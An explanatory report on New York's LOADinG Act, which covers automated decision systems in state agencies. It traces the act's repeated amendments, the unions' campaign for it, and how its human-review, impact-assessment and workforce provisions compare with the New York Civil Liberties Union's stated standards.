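# The New York Civil Liberties Union and New York's LOADinG Act on automated decisions by state agencies

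## The LOADinG Act and the groups around it

The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act) is a New York State law on software that state agencies use to make, or help make, decisions about people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. As signed, it barred agencies from using such software on matters affecting people's rights and benefits unless a trained person with real authority oversaw it, and it required agencies to study each system for accuracy and bias before use. Neither rule is law today. New York repealed both in February 2025, restored them in altered form in December 2025 and repealed them again in February 2026. The remaining provisions mostly protect public employees' jobs, though some require disclosure. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) has called for strong safeguards on this kind of government software, but it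 has made no known public statement supporting or opposing the LOADinG Act itself.

The NYCLU is the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, which litigates and lobbies nationally over constitutional rights. It has eight offices and more than 180,000 members and supporters. Daniel Schwarz is its technology strategist. In testimony to the State Assembly, the NYCLU (2024) said its technology work aims to expand privacy rights and make the use of algorithms more transparent and accountable. Its lobbying in Albany, the state capital, includes testimony, memoranda on bills and joint letters to the governor. In March 2025, it signed a letter supporting a bill on the privacy of health data (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2025). That December, it joined several civic groups in asking Governor Hochul to stop mayors from keeping referendum questions off the ballot (Citizens Union,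 *Urging Signature of S590A (Krueger)/A3665A (Simone)*, 2025).

The NYCLU defines automated decision systems (ADS) as "software tools or processes that automate, replace, or aid human decision-making". The final text of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), uses the term "automated decision-making system". It defines this in nearly the same way, as software that uses algorithms, computational models or artificial intelligence "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making".

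Suppose a program checks a claim for unemployment benefits against wage records and a list of eligibility rules. The program is an ADS whether it replaces a human decision by denying the claim itself or supports one by marking the claim as doubtful for a caseworker to decide. It does not have to use machine learning, since a fixed list of rules is enough. The act excluded calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and tools for office chores such as ordering supplies, but seemingly only where the tool had no material effect on anyone's rights, benefits, safety or welfare. A spreadsheet that worked out a family's child care assistance could arguably still have counted as an ADS.

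### How the bill became law

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat elected in 2022 who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced the bill on 5 June 2023, the date on its first print, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023). In an interview for Route Fifty's *Loading Act’s author on New York’s AI agenda* (2025), she recalled that the bill was then "closer to the name" and that she wanted the legislature to have more oversight of how state government used AI. The emphasis had changed by October 2024, when Gonzalez and Cilento wrote in *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly* that the bill "does not require legislative oversight of automated decision-making tools". The final text still required agencies to send their assessments to the leaders of both houses.

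Both houses have to pass the same text, so a bill usually has a sponsor in each. Assemblymember Steven Otis sponsored the Assembly companion bill, A.9430, which dates from 14 March 2024 and lists five co-sponsors. The Senate version had moved further by then. *S 7543*, the bill's page on the legislation-tracking site Open States, shows that Gonzalez's committee took up an amended version in January 2024. By mid-February the bill was on the Senate calendar, and it stayed there, awaiting a vote, for more than three months.

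Gonzalez amended the bill for the last time on 3 June 2024. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that dislikes the result, traces the workforce protections to that date in its brief *New York's LOADinG Act*. These protections bar the use of automated systems to displace public employees or take over their existing duties. For the previous year, even after an earlier amendment, the bill had contained no employment provisions. There is little public record of the negotiations behind the change, although Gonzalez told Route Fifty that she had passed the bill "with the AFL-CIO", the federation of labor unions.

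Both houses passed the new version three days later, on 6 June. The New York State Senate's official transcript, *Regular Session* (2024), records a Senate vote of 60 to 0. The secretary read the bill's last section, called the roll and announced the result, and no senator spoke about the bill. The next item, a constitutional amendment on prison labor, drew a speech and fourteen votes against. Members expected that day to be the last of the session, and dozens of bills passed in the same way as this one, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that senators had carefully considered human review of software, though it does suggest that none of them strongly objected.

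The Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for Otis's and passed it the same day, but the Open States history gives no vote count. StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* called New York the first state to pass such legislation. Koprowski (2024), writing for the state bar association in *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses*, listed the uses Gonzalez had in mind: agencies relied on automated decisions to issue driver's licenses, award public benefits, process applications for low-income housing and review state taxes.

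The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until 19 December 2024. She signed it two days later, and it became Chapter 674 of that year's laws. Under its final section, the act took effect at once, except for the part with the human-review and assessment rules, which was to start a year later.

### Chapter amendments and the four enactments

A New York governor who likes only part of a bill can negotiate a chapter amendment instead of vetoing it. Her office and legislative leaders agree privately on changes, she signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature soon passes the changes as a second bill. The name comes from the chapter number that each new law takes in that year's statutes. By the Manhattan Institute's count, Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. Because only the two statutes are public, the record doesn't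 show who wanted the human-review rules removed or what they offered in return.

The LOADinG Act has been through this twice, which makes four enactments in fourteen months:

- 21 December 2024, Chapter 674 of 2024 (the 2024 act): human review, impact assessments and workforce protections, all for state agencies.
- February 2025, Chapter 96 of 2025 (the first chapter amendment): repeal of the review and assessment rules, with the core workforce protections kept and a public inventory of AI systems added.
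- December 2025, Chapter 711 of 2025 (the 2025 expansion): impact assessments and a form of human review restored, now for local as well as state agencies, and workforce protections extended to school districts and public universities.
- February 2026, Chapter 86 of 2026 (the second chapter amendment): repeal of the restored rules, with workforce protections extended to employees of counties, cities, towns and villages.

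Neither version of the review and assessment rules ever bound an agency, because their start dates were delayed. The 2024 rules were due to begin on 21 December 2025, but the first chapter amendment removed them ten months earlier.

An account of the law written between two of these dates can easily mislead. The Associated Press' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* (27 December 2024) reported that agencies would have to assess their software and could not let a machine decide on unemployment benefits or child care assistance unless a human was consistently monitoring it. This fairly described the bill Hochul had just signed, but it was out of date within two months. By March 2025 Gonzalez was talking to Route Fifty about a "chapter version" of her bill, which she called the public sector AI and worker protection law. She described its inventory, labor protections and disclosure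 of hiring and promotion tools, but did not mention human review.

The same thing happened a year later. Gonzalez's committee submitted its yearly summary, the New York State Senate's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), on 5 January 2026. Only two of the 23 bills the committee approved in 2025 passed both houses, and one of them was the expansion, with its impact assessments. The second chapter amendment repealed those assessments in February 2026.

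### Who campaigned for the bill

The bill awaited the governor's signature from June to December 2024. The fullest public case for signing it was an October article in the Albany *Times Union* by Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO. They argued mainly that automated systems had harmed the public. They wrote that 25 states relied on systems from the consulting firm Deloitte to run Medicaid or other benefit programs, and that errors in those systems had led to wrongful denials and cancellations that took years and millions of dollars to fix. They also cited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again. The news organization ProPublica had found it racially biased in 2016, and later research had found it no more accurate than an untrained person.

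The benefits example illustrates the general worry well but fits this bill less well. Medicaid and SNAP, the food assistance program that the article also mentions, are federal programs that states administer, and the final text excluded such programs from its definition of a "public assistance benefit". A separate clause on systems with a material impact on anyone's welfare might have covered them anyway, but the article does not discuss this.

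The Public Employees Federation, a union that then represented about 56,000 workers, drafted a letter for its members to send to Hochul. *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024) quoted the union's legislative director, Patrick Lyons, who presented the bill as primarily a transparency measure. He reasoned that an agency can fix a discriminatory algorithm more easily before it goes into use than after, and said the union's goal was "to affirm that individual rights are protected". On 13 December, the NYC Central Labor Council, the city's union federation, issued *Take Action* (2024), a call for letters that gave equal weight to preventing AI from eliminating jobs and preventing it from producing discriminatory results.

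A separate letter campaign, Action Network's *Tell Hochul to sign the LOADinG Act*, was the most political of these appeals. It opened with Donald Trump's election and his closeness to technology billionaires, then said the act would end the use of systems found to be biased, make their evaluations regular and public, and prevent the displacement of state employees.

Two former deputy commissioners of the state tax department, who had run such systems, criticized the bill. They told Williams that the definition would cover the ordinary automated rules the department uses to process returns, pay refunds and pick taxpayers for audit. One of them, Argi O'Leary, objected to the thirty-day wait before an agency could use a changed system. O'Leary said each new fraud scheme would trigger another wait, during which the department would have to hold up returns or pay the fraudsters. The other, Bill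 Comiskey, called the bill "overkill" because department employees already had the final say over any assessment and taxpayers could contest it.

After Hochul signed the act, the unions spoke more about the workforce. The Public Employees Federation (2024) hoped that the law would bring transparency and praised it as a "rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". Cilento, of the New York State AFL-CIO, welcomed transparency about AI and "commonsense protections for the state workforce". Neither statement mentions human review or impact assessments. The unions may have known that those rules would be removed, but they had good reason to talk about jobs anyway, so the statements alone don't settle whether they did.

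Similar groups campaigned for the expansion in 2025. The Public Employees Federation (2025) wrote to Hochul that July asking her to sign the new bill, noting that it would cover local governments, school districts and the public universities. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, also supported the bill, arguing that governments often used AI with no oversight and without the knowledge of the people affected.

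None of these groups appears to have published a list of the organizations behind the 2024 bill. The Action Network page names one ally, the AFL-CIO, and Williams's survey of supporters and critics does not mention the NYCLU. Because the NYCLU adds its name to joint letters when it wants a bill signed, its absence is some evidence that it stayed out of the campaign. It is poor evidence of what the NYCLU thought of the bill, since this was a labor campaign and an organization can favor a bill without joining the push for it. In September 2024, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, the NYCLU recommended three other texts to legislators as models in its testimony, but not the LOADinG Act. However, those legislators had passed the act three months earlier and did not need persuading.

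## What the NYCLU has said about automated decisions by government

The NYCLU has commented on government algorithms since at least 2017, and its general views are well documented. However, no known NYCLU testimony, memorandum, press release or letter names the LOADinG Act or its bill number, S.7543, and there is no known NYCLU statement on the bills that later revised it. An unpublished letter that states its position may exist in the 2024 act's bill jacket, the file where the state keeps letters that supporters and opponents sent to the governor's office when the bill reached her.

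### Where the act might have come up

The act would have been relevant to several NYCLU documents. In its October 2023 testimony to two Assembly committees, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Workforce*, the NYCLU discussed hiring software and workplace surveillance, and briefly discussed government use of automated systems. It asked the legislature to consider requiring state agencies to provide basic information about every ADS they used, and cited public registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki as proof that this was feasible. The NYCLU did not mention S.7543, which Gonzalez had introduced four months earlier, although it criticized one hiring bill by number and recommended the language of another.

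The three models that Schwarz (2024), in *Consumer Protection and Safety Relating to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended to the Assembly on 20 September were these:

- The Digital Fairness Act is a privacy and anti-discrimination bill that would also regulate government ADS.
- The Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act (BOT Act) would make employers commission impartial assessments of the software they use on applicants and workers, publish the results and let people ask for human review.
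- A July 2024 circular letter from the state's Department of Financial Services tells insurers to show that their data and models have a clear relationship to risk, to check for unfair effects on protected groups and to give applicants detailed reasons for adverse decisions.

The act's absence from the NYCLU's recommendations a month later is harder to explain. The City Council's technology committee was considering bills on city agencies' own use of AI, which is much closer to the subject of the LOADinG Act. *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* recommended the same three texts, two of which are mainly about employers and insurers. The LOADinG Act would have been an obvious model to add if the NYCLU had thought well of it, so its absence is modest evidence that the NYCLU did not consider it exemplary. But Schwarz may have reused his list, because the sentence recommending the three texts in the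 NYCLU's *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Technology* is the same as in September, with "Council" in place of "Legislature".

None of this amounts to opposition, since the NYCLU openly criticizes bills it dislikes, as it did at that same hearing. Its silence is not evidence of support either, because it endorses bills by number just as readily.

### The argument for regulation

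Schwarz's September 2024 testimony is the NYCLU's fullest recent argument about ADS, and it covers businesses as well as agencies. He conceded that these systems increase speed and scale, but said that efficiency is valuable only if the decisions are good, and he gave several reasons to doubt that they are.

One problem is that vendors treat their code as proprietary and agencies often deploy it without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot check it. Meanwhile, people tend to assume that software is more neutral than a human official. Schwarz's main example is a Medicaid system in Arkansas that incorrectly assessed how much care people with cerebral palsy or diabetes needed. The fault came to light only after lengthy litigation and the disclosure of the code, according to the 2018 AI Now Institute report he cites. He also described a DNA analysis tool that New York City's medical examiner had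 used. An independent review of its source code raised serious doubts about its validity, including whether someone had skewed it to produce more matches.

In both cases outsiders needed the code to understand what was wrong, which supports the demand for disclosure. The cases don't show how common such faults are, because people had reason to investigate these two systems. The NYCLU could fairly reply that nobody can measure the overall rate of faults while most systems stay secret.

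Schwarz's next reason is that a machine-learning system finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases, so if the records reflect discrimination, the results will too. He gave the example of police software trained on records of the New York Police Department's unconstitutional and racially biased stops. He also cited a widely used health care algorithm that failed to identify many Black patients' health risks, which made those patients less likely to get treatment. This reason doesn't apply to every system that meets the NYCLU's definition of an ADS. A program that applies a fixed list of eligibility rules doesn't learn from past records, though the rules themselves may be unfair. The argument about secrecy applies to both kinds of system.

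Schwarz had a different objection to the risk assessment tools that courts use to score how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Unlike some people, he rejected such predictions even when the data was sound. He said that such a tool judges defendants by what other people did in the past and takes away their ability to make the case that they will appear. Neither a more accurate tool nor an audit for accuracy or bias would resolve this objection.

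Finally, Schwarz argued that people cannot effectively challenge a decision if they do not know that software was involved. His example was an Indiana system that blocked hundreds of thousands of people from vital support services and left them struggling to challenge the decisions. He cited an NPR report and a *Guardian* article by Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*. The testimony covers the case in one sentence and does not explain what went wrong. The case also fits his point imperfectly, because people who lose their benefits know it, even if they don't know why or whether a program made the decision. It is better evidence that people need explanations and a workable appeal than that they are unaware of being harmed.

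The argument is weakest on how software compares with the people it replaces or assists. Schwarz warned of "automating existing human error and bias", so he accepted that officials already make biased and mistaken decisions, but he cited no evidence that agencies decide worse with software than without it. The NYCLU's best answer, from its 2023 testimony, is that software can increase the speed and scale of flawed decisions. A bad rule in a statewide program can harm everyone who applies, not just the people in one careless caseworker's caseload. That is a good reason to examine a program before using it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person on average.

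### What the NYCLU wants the law to require

Schwarz said any regulation must cover ADS broadly and mandate comprehensive, impartial impact assessments. He said it must also give affected people clear notice, a chance to contest results and a way to request reasonable accommodations, such as an alternative for someone whose disability makes a tool unusable. He wanted data privacy audits, and consultation with experts and affected people before and throughout a system's use. He also called for bans or moratoria on systems with a significant discriminatory impact or a high risk of one. His examples of high-risk systems included biometric surveillance and software that infers emotion or personality from a person's face or voice.

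The proposed Digital Fairness Act would turn most of this into detailed rules for government. The NYCLU's *Digital Fairness Act* (2023), a memorandum to legislators, "strongly supports" the bill and urges its immediate passage. The New York State Assembly's *Digital Fairness Act* (2023), the text of the bill, covers local governments and public benefit corporations as well as state agencies.

If the state labor department wanted to buy the program described earlier, which checks claims for unemployment benefits, it would first have to hire a neutral third party to assess the program. The assessor would study the program's design and training data, its statistical effects on groups that the state's human rights law protects, its effects on privacy and security, and the risk of inaccurate or biased decisions. The department would have to publish the assessment, accept public comments for 45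 days and post its responses. It would need a new assessment every two years.

At least 90 days before acquiring the program, the department would also have to publish a policy on its use. The policy would describe what the program could do, what data it used, who else could see that data and what the program would cost. After another comment period and a public hearing, the department would need the state legislature's approval. A city or county agency would need its local council's approval instead.

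Once the program was running, the department would have to tell claimants that it was in use. It would also have to explain each decision in plain language, including the variables considered, how much humans were involved and whether the final decision departed from the program's recommendation. If the department refused a claim, the claimant could ask for human review. If the reviewer upheld the refusal, the claimant could sue over a violation of these rules. The claimant could also sue if the reviewer reversed the refusal but the department did not remedy the harm it had caused. A successful claimant would receive at least $10,000 for each violation, plus legal fees.

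The bill would support these duties by restricting state spending. The state could not pay for a system that helps decide people's rights or benefits unless it used only open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. It also could not pay for a system that discriminated, or one that made final decisions on people's legal rights without human intervention. After such a decision, a claimant could request a separate review.

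The NYCLU's summary is slightly stronger than the bill's text in one respect. The NYCLU writes that a government system would have to "undergo and pass" a civil rights audit before use, but the bill requires the agency to obtain and publish an assessment without setting a standard for passing. The closest the bill comes to such a standard is its ban on paying for a discriminatory system.

These demanding standards remain a proposal. The bill was in an Assembly committee in January 2024, and a year later the NYCLU was still asking the legislature to pass it. New York has no experience to show whether agencies could get every such system through an outside assessment and a legislative vote, or how long that would take.

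### How it has treated weaker bills

The NYCLU has not always insisted on rules this strict. In 2017, it testified for Int. 1696, a City Council bill on government algorithms. The bill's sponsor, James Vacca, had proposed broad transparency requirements, but the Council reduced the bill to a task force that would study the subject and make recommendations. The NYCLU still welcomed the bill's passage. Rashida Richardson, then the NYCLU's legislative counsel, said that no other bill in the nation had taken such a broad view of the problem.

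Schwarz (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Used by Agencies*, told the Council that the task force had not examined a single system and had produced only broad guidelines. Members from outside government had asked to see specific systems, without success. The NYCLU had sent open letters offering advice, and later joined other groups in publishing a critical "shadow report". Outsiders still had to piece together what agencies were using from public records requests, lawsuits and procurement data. Schwarz nevertheless listed software that agencies used to place students in schools, identify suspected benefit fraud and predict which families were at risk of homelessness.

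Schwarz gave "qualified support" to Intro 1806, which would have made city agencies report every automated decision system they used, including what it measured, what decisions it made, who had developed it and how long it had been in use. He called this a modest but necessary first step, since the public and the Council could not design better safeguards without knowing what systems existed. For systems that affected people's lives and rights, he also wanted detailed documentation and an analysis of racial equity.

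One of Schwarz's reservations about Intro 1806 was that it covered too much. Its definition could include virus scanners and automatic software updates, which might make the reports unworkable for agencies and tedious for the public. He proposed excluding routine tools for cybersecurity and data backup. The Digital Fairness Act, which the NYCLU now recommends, has a similarly broad definition without that exclusion. Its approval, notice and review rules apply only to systems that help to determine people's rights, benefits, opportunities or services, but its requirement for an outside assessment has no such limit. Schwarz's criticism therefore applies more strongly to this bill, because an outside assessment is a much heavier burden than an entry in a yearly report.

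At the same hearing, Schwarz objected to the exceptions in Intro 1447, a bill to create an annual inventory of city data. The NYCLU supported the bill's purpose, but the exceptions would have let agencies withhold information on grounds such as public safety, privacy or trade secrets. Schwarz expected agencies to rely on them most in areas like policing, where he thought disclosure mattered most.

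The NYCLU has been harsher about weak audits. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to audit some hiring software for bias. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, Schwarz called it "far too weak". He said that it covered few tools, required only limited audits and let employers publish only some of the results. The law also did not prohibit tools that turned out to discriminate. The NYCLU had made a similar complaint in 2023 about a state bill on hiring software, A.567/S.5641. The bill did not specify who would carry out the audits, so vendors could do them themselves or hire friendly firms and report no bias. The NYCLU said this would "give cover" to vendors selling discriminatory systems. It also wanted rejected applicants to be able to sue, because it doubted that state officials had the capacity to enforce the law alone.

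This helps to explain the NYCLU's response to the city bills of October 2024. Schwarz opposed Intros 199, 926 and 1024 as drafted, saying they lacked clear requirements, covered too little and risked entrenching ineffective regulation, but he offered to work with the sponsors on changes. The Council passed all three in November 2025 as the GUARD Act, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). Together they create an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, set standards for fairness testing and privacy, and require a public list of the systems the office has assessed before use. The announcement includes no comment from the NYCLU. The sponsors had a year to revise the bills, so Schwarz's objections may not apply to the versions that passed.

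The NYCLU may have become less willing to accept first steps after seeing the task force and Local Law 144 fall short. But the bills also differed in that Intro 1806 offered only disclosure, while the 2024 bills were supposed to provide safeguards. A poor safeguard can reassure people without protecting them. This record makes it hard to guess how the NYCLU would have judged the LOADinG Act. It could plausibly have offered qualified support, or opposed the bill until its sponsors amended it.

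### Priorities after the act became law

The NYCLU's January 2025 memorandum, *Protect Privacy and Guard Against Surveillance*, came out after Hochul signed the LOADinG Act and before the first chapter amendment. It is mostly about surveillance. The NYCLU warned that the second Trump administration could use modern technology against immigrants, protesters and people seeking abortions, and it asked the state to stop sharing data with federal authorities. It also called for a ban on biometric surveillance, limits on license plate readers and police drones, and safeguards for digital identity cards.

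The NYCLU again listed the Digital Fairness Act and the BOT Act, but did not mention the LOADinG Act or the software that agencies use to decide on benefits. It had little reason to include a law that the governor had just signed in a short list of bills to pass, though it could have included a request to leave that law's safeguards alone.

In October 2025, while the expansion was awaiting Hochul's signature, the NYCLU (2025) testified to two Assembly committees about consumer privacy. It recommended that the Assembly extend to all consumer data the approach it had already taken to young people's information and electronic health data. The NYCLU's published summary of the testimony does not mention government ADS. The following January, a month before the second chapter amendment, Gonzalez's committee held a hearing on high-risk AI. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) lists a panel of advocates,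 but the hearing notice, *Public Hearing* (New York State Senate, 2026), gave the subject as the private sector's use of AI, not the government's.

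## Human review and impact assessments in the 2024 act

The NYCLU has published no known judgment of the 2024 act, so finding out how far the act met the group's standards means comparing the texts. New York repealed the act's rules on human review and impact assessments before any agency or court had to apply them, so the comparison depends heavily on their wording.

### Software and uses covered

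The New York State Assembly's final text covered software that supports or replaces human decisions. It gave the example of systems that apply fixed rules or machine learning to data and produce recommendations or predictions "without meaningful human discretion". Because this was only an example, the text also covered tools that supported a caseworker's decision but left the final choice to the caseworker.

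The act seems to have excluded spreadsheets and office tools only if they had no material effect on anyone. The exclusion is clumsily worded, though, and an agency could have argued that this condition applied only to tools for internal management and that every spreadsheet was therefore exempt.

The act applied to state departments, public authorities, boards and similar bodies, but not to the legislature or the courts. It covered city and county agencies only when they acted on behalf of a state agency. It therefore did not cover several of the NYCLU's examples of harmful software, including the tools used by New York City's police and medical examiner and the risk scores used by courts.

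A state agency could not use or buy an automated system without meaningful human review if the system helped it perform a function that:

- related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit, which included cash, child care, housing, education and unemployment benefits;
- would have a material impact on any individual's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare; or
- affected any right that a statute or a constitution gave an individual.

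The last category was potentially the broadest, because the effect on a right did not have to be material. It could have covered, for instance, the automated rules the tax department uses to issue refunds.

### Three meanings of human review

"Human review" can mean that a person watches how a system performs and steps in when it goes wrong. It can mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect. It can also mean that someone who receives an unfavorable decision may appeal to a person, who looks at the case again. An agency could provide one of these without the others. For example, a supervisor could monitor a program that refuses thousands of claims a week without reading any of the claims.

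The act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by one or more people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functionality and were trained to use it. They also needed the authority "to intervene or alter the decision under review", including the power to approve, deny or modify any of the system's recommendations or decisions. The review had to be "continued and operational", a phrase the act did not define.

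The act is most naturally read as requiring oversight of the system rather than review of each decision. Reviewers had to have the power to change any decision, but the act did not require them to look at every one. The definition also allowed for decisions "made by the automated system", which would be odd if a person had to approve them all. Someone could still argue that "the decision under review" meant each decision. O'Leary, the former tax official, told Williams that the law was "unworkable" if it meant a person had to check each output before the agency acted on it.

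Published descriptions of the bill's human review requirement differed. An Associated Press story on ABC News described consistent monitoring, which is close to the bill's text. The New York State Bar Association's article said the bill targeted automated decisions made "without a real person signing off on the process", which sounds more like requiring a person to approve each decision.

The bill's earlier versions give some support to the oversight reading. The New York State Senate's January 2024 version banned the same high-stakes uses unless a law specifically authorized them, with no exception for human review. This probably explains Gonzalez's remark that the bill was once "closer to the name". That version was also closer to the Digital Fairness Act, under which the legislature would have to approve such systems.

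Otis amended the Assembly bill on 17 May, according to Open States' *A 9430*. His version, the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A09430* (2024), replaced legislative authorization with "review or oversight" by trained people who could alter a decision. The final amendment on 3 June changed "or" to "and", added "control" and required reviewers to control the automated process. The sponsors gave reviewers more power but did not require them to approve every decision.

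State policy already required staff approval for some software. The NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) required state agency staff to "make the final decisions" on matters affecting the public and prohibited automated final decisions. The policy was stricter than the act but covered less software, since it excluded basic automation and simple if-then rules. A program that checked benefit claims against a fixed list of rules might have fallen under the act but not the policy. Agencies could also ask the office for exceptions to the policy.

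The act created no right of appeal to a person. People kept whatever appeals other laws gave them.

A trained person overseeing a program might well notice if it suddenly refused twice as many claims as usual, but would be much less likely to catch one wrong refusal among thousands. The act did not set the share of decisions reviewers had to check or require agencies to record how often reviewers overruled the software.

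### The impact assessment

An agency that wanted to use a system with human review also had to assess the system or have someone else assess it. The assessment had to be "substantially completed", which might have let an agency start using the system before the assessment was finished. At least one of the people responsible for the human review had to sign the assessment. This would have made a named person answerable for it, but that person would have been vouching for a system they also supervised.

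The May version required an assessment of every automated decision-making system. The final text applied this requirement to systems that the act permitted with human review, so an agency could have argued that its lower-stakes systems needed no assessment.

The assessment had to describe the system's objectives, evaluate whether the system could achieve them, summarize its algorithms and describe its design and training data. The agency then had to test for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination. The act listed traits to check, including race, religion, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and lawful source of income. The agency had to outline remedies for any differences it found between groups. The list omitted age, which the state's human rights law protects, but the general duty to test for bias might have covered it.

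Testing also had to cover cybersecurity, privacy, public health and safety, and foreseeable misuse. Finally, the agency had to explain what sensitive data the system needed, how it used and stored that data, and what control people had over it.

The agency had to repeat the impact assessment at least every two years, and before any material change that might alter the system's results. For example, the labor department would probably have needed a new assessment before changing how its program matched claimants' names to wage records.

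If an assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using both the system and any information it had produced. This severe rule set no threshold for how much bias was too much and no explicit period for repairs. It also fit awkwardly with the duty to outline remedies, which assumes that an agency can fix some differences. Adam Thimmesch, a tax law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Williams that no law could be expected to remove all discrimination from automated systems, and argued that a system less discriminatory than people acting alone could still improve public services. The rule might also have discouraged candor, since the people signing an assessment would have known that finding bias would shut the system down.

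The agency had to send each assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses at least thirty days before it began using the system. It also had to publish the assessment on its website, but it could redact information if it decided that disclosure would substantially harm public health or safety, infringe privacy or significantly weaken its ability to protect its technology or operations.

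The June amendment added a wider exception for systems that included technology for detecting fraud, identity theft or other illegal activity. Agencies using these systems did not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. Both exceptions required the agency to publish an explanation of how it decided what to redact, but no outside body would have checked the decision. Schwarz had objected to similar exceptions in a city bill in 2020.

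The act also gave agencies a year from its signing to tell the legislature about the systems they already used. They had to give each system's purpose, vendors and start date, describe the human discretion it supported or replaced, and summarize any assessments. The act required only this disclosure by that deadline, although Williams reported that agencies would have to submit full assessments of current systems by then. The act did not require agencies to make the disclosure public.

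### How the act compares with the NYCLU's standards

Most of the standards below come from Schwarz's September 2024 testimony. The human intervention standard comes from the Digital Fairness Act, and the enforcement standard comes from that bill and from his criticism of New York City's hiring law. The ratings are an interpretation of the act's text, and the NYCLU has not endorsed them.

| NYCLU standard | What the 2024 act provided | Rating |
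|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage of ADS | Broad definition of software, but state agencies only | Partly met |
| Comprehensive impact assessment | Tests for accuracy, bias, privacy, security, safety and misuse | Met |
| Impartial assessor | Agency could assess its own system; a reviewer signed | Absent |
| Public transparency | Published assessments, with wide redactions | Partly met |
| Notice to affected people | Assessment described a notice procedure, "if any" | Absent |
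| Chance to contest results | No appeal or human review on request | Absent |
| Human intervention in final decisions | Oversight by people who could change decisions | Partly met |
| Reasonable accommodations | No provision | Absent |
| Data privacy audits | Privacy testing within the agency's assessment | Partly met |
| Consultation with experts and affected people | No provision | Absent |
| Bans on discriminatory or high-risk systems | Shutdown after a finding of bias; no ban on whole types of system | Partly met |
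| Effective enforcement | No penalty, enforcement body or right to sue | Absent |

The act was strongest in what it required agencies to find out about their software and weakest in what it required them to do for the people affected. The missing notice requirement is an example. Michelle Merola, a lawyer at Hodgson Russ, told Williams that the wording created an "ambiguity" because agencies had to describe how they might notify people, but no clause clearly required them to do so. The words "if any" suggest that an agency could have reported having no notification procedure and still complied.

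The act would have let agencies assess their own programs without an independent assessor. An agency that had already paid for a program would have had an obvious reason to judge it leniently. The NYCLU had objected in 2023 to a similar provision in a state hiring bill, which would have let vendors audit their own products.

To enforce the act, the governor and legislative leaders, who would have received the assessments, could have put pressure on an agency. A person harmed by a system might also have tried an Article 78 proceeding, New York's general court procedure for challenging unlawful agency action. It is uncertain whether a judge would have overturned an individual decision because an agency had skipped an assessment.

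### A refused benefits claim

Suppose the labor department uses a program to check unemployment claims against wage records. An employer has misspelled a claimant's name, so the program misses half her wages and flags her as ineligible, and the department refuses her claim.

The 2024 act named unemployment benefits, so if its rules had been in force, the department would have needed trained reviewers who could overrule the program. It would also have needed a signed impact assessment, sent to the governor and legislative leaders and posted online. The department would have satisfied the human-review rule if a trained caseworker had examined the flag and agreed with it. It would probably also have satisfied the rule if the program had issued the refusal itself while a trained supervisor monitored the results and could reverse them.

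The act did not require the department to tell the claimant that it had used a program or what the program had found. If she suspected that it had used one, she could look for the assessment online, but it would describe the program in general, not her missing wages. The department might also have redacted parts of the assessment on the ground that the program helped to detect fraud.

She could have requested the hearing that other law already gives unemployment claimants, which might have revealed the mistake. If a later assessment had found the program biased, the department would have had to stop using it, but the act did not specify whether the department had to reopen past refusals.

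The Digital Fairness Act, the bill the NYCLU supports, would put her in a much stronger position. She would learn from the explanation it requires that the refusal depended on wage records, and would have good reason to check them. The bill would then let her request human review and, if that failed, sue. A court could award damages and order the department to act.

If the department changed the program, it would have to keep a copy of the old version so that people could challenge earlier decisions. It would also have to publish yearly figures on requests for human review and their outcomes. A high rate of reversals would be a warning that the program was making mistakes.

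The 2024 act was better in one respect than the Digital Fairness Act, which leaves the requirements for human review to rules that state officials may write later. The 2024 act required reviewers to understand the system, have training in it and have the power to change its decisions. A claimant would do best with the Digital Fairness Act's right to request a review and the 2024 act's definition of a reviewer.

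### Workforce protections

Under the workforce protections added on 3 June 2024, an agency's use of an automated system could not lead to any employee's discharge, displacement or loss of position. Displacement included partial displacement, such as a cut in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. The use of a system also could not affect employees' rights under existing collective bargaining agreements or their unions' standing as their representatives.

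The act also barred agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to an automated system. If caseworkers at the labor department checked wage records by hand, the department could not have given that task to its program, even if every caseworker kept the same job and pay. The ban would have applied even to a program that was more accurate, had passed its assessment and had a trained person supervising it.

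Another clause barred the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". If the state created a new housing grant, for example, an agency might have been unable to use software to check eligibility, even from the start, because caseworkers ordinarily do that work. The Manhattan Institute found no obvious precedent for such a rule in American public-sector labor law. The bar on transferring existing duties applied to transfers "to an automated decision-making system", but the clause on future duties did not specify a recipient, so it was unclear whether it also covered work given to contractors.

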